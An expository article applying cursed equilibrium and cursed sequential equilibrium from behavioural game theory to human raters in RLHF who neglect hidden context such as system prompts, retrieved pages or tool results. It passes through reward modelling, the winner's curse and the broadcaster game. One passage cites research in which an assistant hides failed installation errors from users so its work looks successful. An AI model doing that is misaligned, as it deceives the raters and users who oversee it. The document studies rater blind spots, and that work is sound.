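# Cursed sequential equilibrium as a model of human raters who neglect the context behind AI outputs

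## What raters see and what stays hidden from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on human raters' judgments of its outputs. Raters usually compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. They often see only part of what the model was given. They may not see the developer's standing instructions, a web page the model consulted, or the first half of the conversation. This missing material is the output's *hidden context*. The model would often have written something else if it had been given different instructions or documents, so a careful rater could use the output to infer what is missing.

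Cursed sequential equilibrium models people who under-use traces of this kind. It comes from behavioural game theory, which builds known human errors into the mathematical study of strategic situations. Meng-Jhang Fong, Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey set it out in the *American Economic Review* in 2025. No published work appears to apply it to people who rate AI outputs, so any such application is for now an illustration, distinct from what the economists proved and what experimenters measured.

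Developers still use human preferences to improve AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a September 2026 system card (the test report that accompanies a new model) that workers help improve its models through "preference selection". *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and cognitive biases among the ways human judges can introduce systematic error into a training signal. If raters tend to neglect hidden context, that would be another source of such error.

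### From a choice to a training signal

The standard procedure still follows the one Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, people write sample answers and the model learns to imitate them. Raters then judge the model's own answers. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Ranking $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each ranking gave 6 to 36.

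These choices train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between the number and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

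The probability that $A$ wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give $A$ an even chance, a lead of 1 gives it about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training infers the scores from recorded choices. For each choice, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, the penalty is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, and training adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty small. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave the winner a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave the winner only 27%.

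A data point in this scheme consists of a prompt, a winner and a loser. It doesn't record what the rater believed about the context in which the model wrote the answers. The record is the same whether the rater marked an answer down for a real fault or for an apparent fault that the system prompt would have explained.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty holds it near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that the model, written as a policy $\pi$ (a rule giving each answer a probability), maximises

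$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Small score differences can therefore have large effects. With $\beta = 0.1$, an undeserved lead of 0.2 makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely, relative to its rival, as it was before. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow when the policy optimises against it.

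Developers vary the procedure. Direct preference optimisation, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives from the same formulas, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still depends on raters' choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely run the pipeline just once; developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. If raters misread a certain kind of answer in the same way each time, they can repeat the mistake in later rounds, on outputs that their earlier mistakes helped to shape.

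### What the rater may not see

Raters may not see the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". To keep length from swaying the ratings and to spare participants fatigue, the researchers used the system prompt to tell every model to answer in around 50 words, and added, "Do not refer to your word limit." Unless participants learned of the limit some other way, they judged terse answers without knowing why the answers were terse.

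The concealment was imperfect. Claude-2 wrote to one participant that its reply would be "limited to about 50 words without directly referring to the word count". Other models ran past the limit and hit a hard cap, and participants complained that answers broke off abruptly. Some participants praised short answers. The researchers themselves could not rule out that the companies behind the commercial models were adding instructions of their own. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the ratings to study how to fit models to individual people's preferences.

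Raters may also not see the documents a model has retrieved. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) entered a model with web search in a general chat contest, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote. Its only opponent was the same model without search. Users in this setting typically assume that a model has no outside information, and the researchers switched off citations to avoid biasing the vote. Over 544 contests, the search version won 143, lost 156 and tied 245, a difference well within chance. Voters did favour it on factual look-ups, which the researchers attribute to the precise figures, dates and names that web pages supply. A reader who thinks the model is working from memory may put such details down to excellent recall or invention, without considering that they could come from a search.

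People may not use sources even when they are on screen. Where citations were visible, Miroyan and colleagues found that votes were about as strongly associated with citations irrelevant to the claim (a coefficient of 0.27) as with citations that supported it (0.29). The analysis is correlational, and it concerns evidence that voters could have checked by clicking. Failing to use such evidence is different from failing to draw inferences about evidence they cannot access.

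Models that run software raise the same problem with tool results. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that ChatGPT users give a thumbs up or down without seeing the online content that the model saw. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user never sees them. If the log shows no errors, the assistant may have left the system alone, or the installation may have failed out of sight. Lang and colleagues represent the rater by a belief about what happened, given what was visible, and assume that the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to expected quality under that belief. Their main results place no restriction on the belief. They also mention an extreme case, which they call unrealistic, in which the rater knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about it. In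 that case, there is no gap between the learned objective and the true one. The gap therefore depends a good deal on how raters form their beliefs, and cursed equilibrium is a theory of how they do so.

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) directly tested the effect of hiding earlier turns of a conversation from raters. Crowd workers judged replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations after seeing none, some or all of the preceding dialogue. Those who saw none rated more replies as relevant and more as useful, which Siro and colleagues attribute to their having no evidence for marking a reply down. Context had mixed effects on agreement between workers, a common check on label quality. For relevance, kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) rose with context from 0.53 to 0.70. For usefulness, it was higher with no earlier dialogue (0.64) than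 with all of it (0.56), perhaps because workers without the earlier dialogue could rely on the user's next message, which they were also shown. Raters can evidently agree while missing the same information. The study is small, and people wrote both sides of the dialogues, so it bears on AI outputs only by analogy. It also doesn't show whether workers were generous by default or failed to make inferences about the missing context.

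The number of samples is easier to overlook. InstructGPT's raters knew how many answers there were because they ranked all of them. In PRISM, the software sent each opening prompt to four models and dropped any that failed or took longer than 30 seconds, so a participant might see three answers with no sign that a fourth model had been prompted. Selecting answers by quality would matter more. A developer could draw sixteen answers and show only the two that an existing reward model scores highest, and a rater who took them for typical output would overestimate the model.

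An intention that the user never expressed does not belong on this list, because it is hidden from the model as well as the rater. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters, who had mostly not written the prompts, could mistake what the user wanted. But an unexpressed intention can affect the answer only through the prompt, which the rater can read, so the answer gives the rater no further evidence about it.

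### Another meaning of "hidden context"

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the phrase for information that affects a rater's label but never reaches the reward model. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The user's income drives the label, the reward model has no access to it, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. A rater's identity, passing moods and the criterion a rater was told to apply can all play this part. (Ordinary preference learning combines such influences by a voting rule, the Borda count, as the three authors prove.)

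"Hidden context" sometimes refers to information that the learning algorithm lacks. Cursedness concerns information that the rater lacks, and Lang and colleagues also distinguish between these two problems. Below, the term always means material that shaped the output and that the rater does not see.

Both kinds of hidden context can affect a single label. Suppose that two raters guess differently about a system prompt they can't see, and so choose different answers. The prompt is hidden from the raters, and their guesses, which no dataset records, are hidden context in Siththaranjan and colleagues' sense. A developer can't repair the labels by giving the reward model the system prompt afterwards, because a rater who never saw the prompt can't choose differently between the same two answers when the prompt is different.

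### An output as evidence

An invented example helps show how much a rater can work out. A company's assistant is instructed to be brief in 30% of conversations. It gives a brief answer 90% of the time with the instruction and 20% of the time without it. The rater knows these figures and reads a brief answer, but cannot see whether the assistant was given the instruction.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a context $z$ after seeing an output $y$:

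$$P(z \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid z)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(y \mid z')\,P(z')}$$

Here that comes to

$$P(\text{instruction} \mid \text{brief}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66$$

The brief answer raises the probability that an instruction was given from 30% to 66%, whereas a long answer would have lowered it to about 5%. If brevity is a fault unless the instruction was given, a rater whose estimate stays at 30% will judge too many brief answers faulty.

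The probability changes only because the assistant is brief 90% of the time in one context and 20% in the other. If it were brief equally often in both, the two likelihoods would cancel and the probability would stay at 30% whatever the rater read. An output is evidence about its hidden context only to the extent that the model acts differently in different contexts.

Real outputs do carry such information. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* that software can recover much of the meaning of a hidden system prompt from a model's answers, but rarely the exact wording. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *GPT, But Backwards* that no existing method reliably reconstructs the exact input from output text alone. A rater with a few answers and no specialised software can reasonably be expected, at most,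 to infer that some hidden prompts are more likely than others.

### Players, types and beliefs

In game theory, the model and the rater are called *players*. The word refers to a position in the game and implies nothing about whether the model has intentions. A player's private information is its *type*. The model's type is the hidden context it is acting on, so the assistant above has two possible types, one with the instruction and one without it.

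A *strategy* is a complete rule for what each type of player does in each situation. The assistant's strategy is the pair of figures 90% and 20%, and the rater's strategy assigns a rating to every possible output. The *prior* is the rater's belief about the type before reading anything, 30% in the example, and the *posterior* is the belief afterwards, 66%. The assistant's strategy falls between *pooling*, where every type acts alike and the posterior equals the prior, and *separating*, where the types act so differently that the action reveals the type.

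An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The idea suits rating because each side's best strategy depends on the other's. What a rater can infer from a brief answer depends on how the model behaves in each context, and training shapes that behaviour according to how raters score brief answers. The usual solution for games played in stages is *sequential equilibrium*, which also requires players to act optimally at every point the game could reach and to draw the correct inference from every action they observe.

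That last requirement is hard to meet, because a rater must know the 90% and the 20% as well as the prior, and use them each time an answer appears. Raters can fall short because nobody told them the figures, which is ignorance. Cursedness is a narrower failing, in which a rater can know that 30% of conversations carry the instruction and that 41% of all answers are brief, and still underestimate how much more often the brief ones come from the assistant with the instruction.

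## Cursed equilibrium in one-shot games

In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) built a theory of this failing for games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. They wanted one explanation for errors in auctions, trade and voting, where people act as if they could learn little from what others do. Their main case was the winner's curse, which gave the theory its name.

### The winner's curse

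In an early experiment that Eyster and Rabin cite, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins worth $8.00 each to students. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

The winner tends to be someone who overestimated the jar's value. If everyone else bid less, they probably thought the jar held less, and their opinions are evidence about what it holds. A careful bidder allows for this by asking what the jar is likely to be worth *if* their bid is the highest. The students apparently bid close to their own estimates instead.

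*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) gives an example that is simple to calculate. Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. Each sees only what is in their own wallet, and they bid for the combined contents of both. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Alice has $30. Bob's wallet holds $50 on average, so if she ignores what winning would imply about his wallet, she values the prize at $80 and bids $80.

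Suppose Bob reasons in the same way and bids $50 more than he holds. Alice then wins only when Bob has less than $30. If he has $s$ dollars, she pays $50 + s$ for a prize worth $30 + s$, and loses $20 every time she wins. In the standard equilibrium each bids twice what they hold, so Alice would have bid $60. Cursedness can also make people bid less than in the standard equilibrium, so it is different from optimism. A bidder holding $80 would bid $130 instead of $160, because this bidder infers too little about a rival's wallet from the rival's high bid.

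Cohen and Li (2026) note in *Cursed Rationalizability* that the winner's curse persists in the laboratory despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among bidders with a great deal of practice. Economists before Eyster and Rabin had modelled an extreme form, in which bidders infer nothing from winning. Eyster and Rabin allowed for partial inference and extended the idea from auctions to other games with private information.

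### What a cursed player gets wrong

A cursed player knows how often other players take each action and how likely each of their types is, but mistakenly treats their actions and types as independent.

Write $p(t)$ for the probability that the other player has type $t$, and $\sigma(a \mid t)$ for the probability that this type takes action $a$. (If a player's own type is informative about the other's, $p$ already takes that into account.) The overall frequency of the action is

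$$\bar\sigma(a) = \sum_t p(t)\,\sigma(a \mid t)$$

A player who reasons correctly works with $\sigma(a \mid t)$, which differs from type to type. A fully cursed player puts $\bar\sigma(a)$ in its place for every type. Between these extremes, a player with cursedness $\chi$ acts on a weighted average:

$$\hat\sigma(a \mid t) = \chi\,\bar\sigma(a) + (1-\chi)\,\sigma(a \mid t)$$

A *χ-cursed equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every player does as well as possible given beliefs of this form. At $\chi = 0$ it is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for one-shot games with private information. At $\chi = 1$ players entirely ignore the link between action and type. Averaging $\hat\sigma(a \mid t)$ over the types gives $\bar\sigma(a)$ for any $\chi$, so a cursed player correctly predicts how often each action occurs.

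The same assumption determines what a player infers about types. Applying Bayes' rule to the distorted strategy gives

$$\hat p(t \mid a) = \left[(1-\chi)\,\frac{\sigma(a \mid t)}{\bar\sigma(a)} + \chi\right] p(t)$$

which is $1-\chi$ times the correct posterior plus $\chi$ times the prior. To illustrate with the assistant that is sometimes told to be brief, a rater with $\chi = 0.5$ who reads a brief answer would stop at 48%, halfway between the prior of 30% and the correct posterior of 66%. A fully cursed rater would stay at 30%.

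Eyster and Rabin introduce the idea with a used car priced at $1,000. Half of cars are lemons, worth nothing to anyone, and the other half are worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which kind this car is. Both parties simultaneously announce whether they want to trade. A seller with a good car will refuse $1,000, so only lemons are sold, and a buyer who reasons correctly declines to trade. A $\chi$-cursed buyer believes a car on sale is good with probability $\chi/2$ and therefore values it at $1{,}500\chi$ dollars. When $\chi > 2/3$, this value exceeds the price, so the buyer agrees to trade and ends up with a lemon.

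This example also helps distinguish cursedness from overconfidence, which economists often use to explain why people trade too much. An overconfident trader gives too much weight to private information, but the car buyer has none, so overconfidence cannot explain the purchase.

### A trade that only one side should want

In the car example, trade could benefit both sides. Eyster and Rabin also devised a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) uses this game with simple numbers. Chance picks one of three equally likely states. Two players then decide simultaneously whether to accept a trade. If both accept, the trade goes ahead, and otherwise both get zero.

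| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs from trade (player 1, player 2) | 3, −3 | 1, −1 | −3, 3 |
| What player 1 knows | State 1 or 2 | State 1 or 2 | State 3 |
| What player 2 knows | State 1 | State 2 or 3 | State 2 or 3 |

Player 1 gains from trade in states 1 and 2 but loses 3 in state 3. Player 1 can tell whether the state is 3, so player 1 accepts in states 1 and 2 and declines in state 3. Player 2 declines on learning that the state is 1. The interesting case is when player 2 knows only that the state is 2 or 3, each with probability one half.

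If this player 2 infers correctly, they realize that their decision matters only if player 1 accepts. Player 1 would decline in state 3, so if a trade goes ahead the state must be 2, where player 2 loses 1. Player 2 therefore declines, and no trade ever happens.

A fully cursed player 2 starts from the same facts. States 2 and 3 are equally likely, and player 1 accepts half the time. Treating these as independent, player 2 gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter:

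| Combination | Player 2's payoff from accepting | True probability | Probability if fully cursed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 2, player 1 accepts | −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| State 2, player 1 declines | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| State 3, player 1 accepts | 3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| State 3, player 1 declines | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Expected payoff** | | **−0.5** | **0.5** |

The cursed player expects to gain 0.5 and accepts. The trade looks attractive only because of the third row, a combination that never occurs. The players then trade in state 2, and player 2 loses 1 each time.

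For a partly cursed player the expected gain is $0.5\chi - 0.5(1-\chi) = \chi - 0.5$, so player 2 is willing to accept once $\chi$ reaches one half. In Eyster and Rabin's original game, the payoffs to player 1 are 1, $\varepsilon$ and −1, and trade requires $\varepsilon \le \chi/(2-\chi)$. Cohen and Li's payoffs are these with $\varepsilon = 1/3$, multiplied by three. Trade requires less cursedness when the loss in state 2 is smaller relative to the imagined gain in state 3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, trade begins at a $\chi$ of about 0.18.

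### Why the mistake can last

Player 2 could play this game many times and find that player 1 accepts exactly as often as expected. Only a record of payoffs would expose the error, because player 2 never receives the hoped-for gain of 3. Eyster and Rabin suggest, without a formal proof, that full cursedness could persist where newcomers can study how earlier players behaved but not what they earned. Rating may be such a setting, because a rater can read thousands of answers and learn how often brief ones appear without ever seeing the instructions behind them.

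But bidders and traders usually see their own results. Cohen and Li (2026) argue that this puts the theory's two assumptions in tension, because people experienced enough to know how others behave should also have noticed their own expensive mistakes. They keep the neglect but drop the requirement that players know the true frequencies. Eyster and Rabin defended the theory mainly on its fit to data. In a version of the wallet auction, the best-fitting $\chi$ was 0.63 for experienced bidders and 1.48 for inexperienced bidders, which is outside the theory's range. Many of the inexperienced bidders bid more than the prize could have been worth, so cursedness was evidently not their only error.

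Read literally, the definition of cursed equilibrium gives player 2 the false belief that player 1 sometimes accepts in state 3. Eyster and Rabin did not find that reading compelling, and thought instead that the player fails to think through how the other side uses its information. Cohen and Li formalize this view with a "virtual game", in which each player replaces the true payoffs with an average over the states they consider possible. For player 2, the average payoff from trade in states 2 and 3 is $(-1 + 3)/2 = 1$. Player 1 accepts half the time, so accepting seems to be worth 0.5, as before. Such a player may predict player 1 perfectly in every state and still forget that the prediction affects the value of the trade.

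The two readings give the same choices in equilibrium, but they suggest different remedies. Better information about what others do might correct a false belief, but it might not help someone who neglects the connection. Cohen and Li favour neglect, partly because of an experiment in which people made similar errors when bidding against computers that copied their own past bids. If raters are cursed in this sense, a rater could correctly state that instructed assistants are usually brief and still mark a brief answer down as though that fact were irrelevant.

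### Where cursedness changes nothing

Cursedness makes no difference when each player's payoff depends only on the actions taken and that player's own type. Someone who wants a painting only to hang at home needs to predict the rival bids but has no reason to care what the rivals know. Eyster and Rabin prove that cursed and standard equilibria then coincide. Their exact condition is a little stricter, because it requires that learning another player's type not change what a player expects to earn from any combination of actions. The coin jar fails this test because hearing the other bidders' estimates would change how much each bidder thinks the jar is worth, even though those estimates don't affect its actual value.

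Similarly, a rater's neglect of the hidden context matters only if that context affects how good the answer is. Ignoring the system prompt does no harm when the rater's only task is to count spelling mistakes, but it may make the rating much less accurate when the task is to judge whether an answer was suitably brief.

The error also disappears under pooling, because actions then really are independent of types. Cursed players in the trading game therefore cannot end up trading in all three states, since player 2's mistake depends on player 1 accepting in some states and declining in others.

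### Moves in sequence

Cursed equilibrium handles the order of moves less well. Suppose player 1 in the trading game answers first, and player 2 answers only after seeing player 1 accept. The theory still predicts trade, though one might expect player 2 to realise that the state cannot be 3. This is because Eyster and Rabin define an action in such a game as a complete plan, fixed in advance, for every situation a player might face. The plan "accept if player 1 has accepted" leads to trade in exactly the same cases as a plain "accept" does when both move at once, so the plans and payoffs are identical in the two games.

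A related weakness concerns what counts as a type. In the theory, players neglect how other players' actions depend on facts settled by chance, but not how they depend on earlier actions by other players. Eyster and Rabin concede that this is psychologically wrong and can make predictions depend on how an analyst writes the game down. Cohen and Li show that cursed equilibrium no longer predicts trade if a third player with no stake in the outcome, instead of chance, picks the state at random. The same problem would arise in a model of rating. If chance draws the system prompt, the prompt is part of the model's type and a cursed rater neglects it. If the developer is a player who chooses the prompt, the rater's task is the same, but the theory predicts that the rater will infer correctly as long as there is no other private information.

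Eyster and Rabin doubted that people would behave alike in the simultaneous and sequential games. They thought players were probably more likely to ignore the information in an action they had not observed, and wrote that "observing actions seems likely to induce more strategic sophistication". A bidder in a sealed auction has to imagine winning and work out what that would imply, while a bidder in an open auction with a rising price watches rivals drop out. Eyster and Rabin thought the second inference easier, and expected voters who see earlier votes to reason better than those who vote simultaneously. Cohen and Li still called the idea plausible in 2026.

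Of the theory's two later extensions, cursed sequential equilibrium keeps the neglect even for actions that players have seen, while Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium limits it to actions they have not seen. A rater judges an output after reading it, so rating is among the cases in which Eyster and Rabin expected their own theory to overstate the error.

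## Cursed sequential equilibrium and slow belief updating

In *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025) assume that players keep neglecting what an action reveals even after they have seen someone take it, an assumption Eyster and Rabin doubted. Standard theory requires players to hold mutually consistent beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule, and choose the best action given what they believe. Cursed sequential equilibrium (CSE) relaxes only the Bayes' rule requirement, as Lin (2024) explains in *Essays in Behavioral Game Theory Solution Concepts*.

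The theory applies to games played in stages, where everyone sees all the actions taken in a stage when it ends. Chance determines each player's type before the first stage, and the prior gives every combination of types a positive probability. Players can take turns, because a stage can give a player only one option. All types of a player must have the same options, because a cursed player imagines that every type plays the same average mix of actions.

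This form fits an AI model that writes an answer and a rater who then scores it. With a single answer, CSE gives the rater the same belief as the formula for one-shot games, a mix of the prior and the correct posterior. CSE adds more when the rater sees several outputs that share one hidden context, such as successive replies in a conversation, because it describes how an error in reading the first reply carries over to the next.

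### From the average strategy to an equilibrium

An observer watches one other player, whose type is written $\theta$ because $t$ now counts stages. The public history $h$ is the record of all actions so far, $\mu(\theta \mid h)$ is the observer's current belief, and $\sigma(a \mid h, \theta)$ is the true probability that type $\theta$ takes action $a$ next.

The definition starts with the *average strategy* at that history, the overall chance of each action given what the observer now believes:

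$$\bar\sigma(a \mid h) = \sum_{\theta} \mu(\theta \mid h)\,\sigma(a \mid h, \theta)$$

Cursed equilibrium takes this average over the prior, while CSE takes it over the observer's current belief. In CSE, a mistake in an early stage therefore also distorts the observer's estimate of how common each action will be later.

The observer then treats each type as if it followed a blend of the average strategy and its own true strategy:

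$$\hat\sigma(a \mid h, \theta) = \chi\,\bar\sigma(a \mid h) + (1-\chi)\,\sigma(a \mid h, \theta)$$

When an action $a$ occurs, the observer updates by the *cursed Bayes' rule*, which is the ordinary rule applied to the blended strategy instead of the true one:

$$\mu(\theta \mid h, a) = \frac{\mu(\theta \mid h)\,\hat\sigma(a \mid h, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \mu(\theta' \mid h)\,\hat\sigma(a \mid h, \theta')}$$

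The rule is undefined for an action that no type was expected to take, because the denominator is then zero. Fong and colleagues handle this much as sequential equilibrium does. They consider strategies in which every type takes every action with at least a tiny probability, so that the rule always works, and then let those tiny probabilities shrink. A belief after an unexpected action is admissible only if it is the limit of beliefs calculated this way, a requirement they call *χ-consistency*.

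The last condition, best response, requires each type of each player to choose an action with the highest expected payoff at every history, given their current belief and the blended strategies they expect others to follow from this stage on. Strategies and beliefs that satisfy both χ-consistency and best response form a χ-cursed sequential equilibrium.

Fong and colleagues give all players the same χ, though they note that the framework easily allows different values. If only one player has private information, the others have no hidden types for that player to misread, so χ affects only the others' reasoning. The informed player also correctly foresees that the others will update slowly.

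### Why the new belief is a weighted average

The cursed Bayes' rule simplifies a good deal. Fong (2024), in *Essays in Behavioral Economics and Game Theory*, writes out the short proof, which turns on the denominator. Substituting the blended strategy gives

$$\sum_{\theta'} \mu(\theta' \mid h)\big[\chi\,\bar\sigma(a \mid h) + (1-\chi)\,\sigma(a \mid h, \theta')\big] = \chi\,\bar\sigma(a \mid h) + (1-\chi)\,\bar\sigma(a \mid h) = \bar\sigma(a \mid h)$$

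The first term follows because the beliefs add up to 1, and the second because the belief-weighted sum of the true strategies is, by definition, the average strategy. Dividing the numerator by $\bar\sigma(a \mid h)$ then yields the central lemma:

$$\mu(\theta \mid h, a) = \chi\,\mu(\theta \mid h) + (1-\chi)\,\frac{\mu(\theta \mid h)\,\sigma(a \mid h, \theta)}{\bar\sigma(a \mid h)}$$

The new belief is χ times the old belief plus $1-\chi$ times the Bayesian update of the old belief.

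Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in the working-paper version of *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, point out that the lemma supports a second interpretation. Under the definition, the observer is wrong about how each type behaves but reasons perfectly from that mistaken belief. The lemma equally describes an observer who knows exactly how each type behaves but fails to update fully. Both interpretations imply the same beliefs about types, so data on those beliefs alone could not show which is right. This resembles the disagreement over whether a cursed trader holds a false belief or merely neglects a connection.

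The error accumulates in the example of the assistant that is sometimes told to be brief. With a prior of 30% and χ at 0.5, a rater who reads one brief answer believes with 48% probability that the assistant has the instruction, when the correct figure is 66%. Suppose a second answer in the same conversation is also brief, and that the two answers are independent apart from the shared instruction. Bayes' rule applied to 48% gives 81%, but the cursed rater moves only halfway from 48% to 81%, reaching 64%. The correct figure after two brief answers is 90%, which is higher than even the 81% because the correct calculation starts from 66%.

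### How far a belief can move

It follows from the lemma that a type always keeps at least a share χ of the probability it had one stage earlier:

$$\mu(\theta \mid h, a) \ge \chi\,\mu(\theta \mid h)$$

Fong and colleagues call this *dampened updating*. The same limit applies to all the other types, so it also caps how fast belief in $\theta$ can rise. In one stage a belief can move at most a fraction $1-\chi$ of the way to 0 or to 1, however strong the evidence. The limit also holds for unexpected actions, which matters for pooling.

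A Bayesian observer who sees an action that some type never takes can rule that type out for good. If χ is above 0, a cursed observer never fully rules out a type with a positive prior, because each stage leaves the belief in that type at no less than χ times its previous value. After $t$ stages, the belief is therefore at least $\chi^t$ times the prior. For a type with a prior of 30% and χ at 0.5, the floor after four stages is just under 2%. The belief reaches the floor only if the evidence in each stage would have ruled the type out completely for a Bayesian. A stage in which all types act alike does not change the belief.

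Even when beliefs update slowly, a later signal can outweigh an earlier one of equal strength. Suppose there are two equally likely types, and a signal is four times as likely to come from the first type as from the second. Under Bayesian updating, an equally strong signal in the other direction would return the belief to 50%. With χ at 0.5, belief in the first type rises to 65% after the first signal and falls to about 48% after the second. The cursed observer ends up leaning slightly towards the later signal because the first one moved the belief too little to offset it.

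When several players are informed, cursedness also links an observer's beliefs about them. Suppose two people each have one of two equally likely types, drawn independently, and both reveal their types at the same time. An observer with χ = 0.5 assigns 62.5% probability to the true pair of types and 12.5% to each of the three false pairs. The observer is then 75% sure of each person's type, but would become 83% sure of the second person's type after learning the first person's for certain. Fong and colleagues note that beliefs about independent types generally stay independent only when χ is exactly 0 or 1.

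### The broadcaster game

Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, isolate slow updating in a game with an honest announcer. They adapted the game from an example suggested by Shengwu Li, a co-author of the rival theory.

The state is good or bad with equal probability, and only a broadcaster knows which. The broadcaster publicly announces "good" or "bad", and a first player chooses In or Out. The broadcaster then makes a second announcement, and a second player chooses In or Out. Choosing Out gives a player 0. Choosing In gives −1 if the state is bad and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, if it is good. The broadcaster earns one unit for each true announcement and nothing for a false one, so it always tells the truth.

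One announcement of "good" should settle the matter. By the lemma, however, a cursed player's belief that the state is good is

$$0.5\chi + (1-\chi) = 1 - 0.5\chi$$

which leaves a probability of $0.5\chi$ on a state that the announcement has ruled out. The first player's expected payoff from In is $\alpha(1 - 0.5\chi) - 0.5\chi$. This is negative, and the player stays out, when

$$\chi > \frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

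The second player has heard "good" twice and learns nothing from the first player's choice, because the first player had no private information. The second player's remaining belief in the bad state is $0.5\chi^2$, so the second player stays out only if $\chi^2$ exceeds the same threshold, $2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. If $\chi$ is between this threshold and its square root, the first player stays out and the second goes in, even though the second announcement only repeats the first.

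With $\alpha = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.4 and its square root is about 0.63, so $\chi = 0.5$ lies between them. The table shows the belief at $\chi = 0.5$ when the game has a third announcement.

| Announcements of "good" so far | Belief that the state is bad | Belief that the state is good | Expected payoff from In |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.09 |
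| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.17 |

Each announcement multiplies the belief in the false state by χ, so after $n$ announcements that belief is $0.5\chi^n$. Anyone with χ below 1 eventually learns the truth, but a higher χ makes learning slower. Belief in the false state drops below 5% after four announcements when χ is 0.5, and after 22 when χ is 0.9. A fully cursed player (χ = 1) never moves from 50%.

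This is hard to believe of a player who understands why the broadcaster tells the truth. Cohen and Li's theory, in which people infer correctly from actions they have seen, predicts that both players choose In after the first "good". Anyone who uses CSE to model raters must accept similar predictions. If a developer's instruction made an assistant begin every reply with a phrase that no uninstructed assistant ever used, a rater with χ at 0.5 and an even prior would, after reading one reply, still see a 25% chance that there was no instruction.

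A cursed player also mispredicts the broadcaster. After hearing "good" once, a player with χ = 0.5 expects to hear it again with probability 75%, when in fact it is certain. A player who tallied the announcements would find that "good" always follows "good" and might start to question that expectation. Experience is therefore more likely to correct the mistake than in a one-shot game, where a cursed player predicts the frequency of each action correctly.

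The number of stages also matters. Two announcements in separate stages reduce the belief in the bad state to 12.5%, but if both arrived in a single stage, the cursed rule would apply only once and leave the belief at 25%. A Bayesian would reach the same belief either way. An analyst who wants to predict the error of a rater reading two answers from the same hidden context must therefore decide whether the rater processes them together or one after the other.

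The dirty faces game, one of Fong and colleagues' published applications, has the same arithmetic. Two players see each other's faces but not their own, and each face is dirty with probability $p$. Both know that at least one face is dirty. In every period, each player either waits or claims to have a dirty face, and the game ends when someone claims. A player gains $\alpha$ for a correct claim and loses 1 for a false one. A player who sees a clean face knows that their own is dirty and claims immediately. So if one player waits, the other's face must be dirty.

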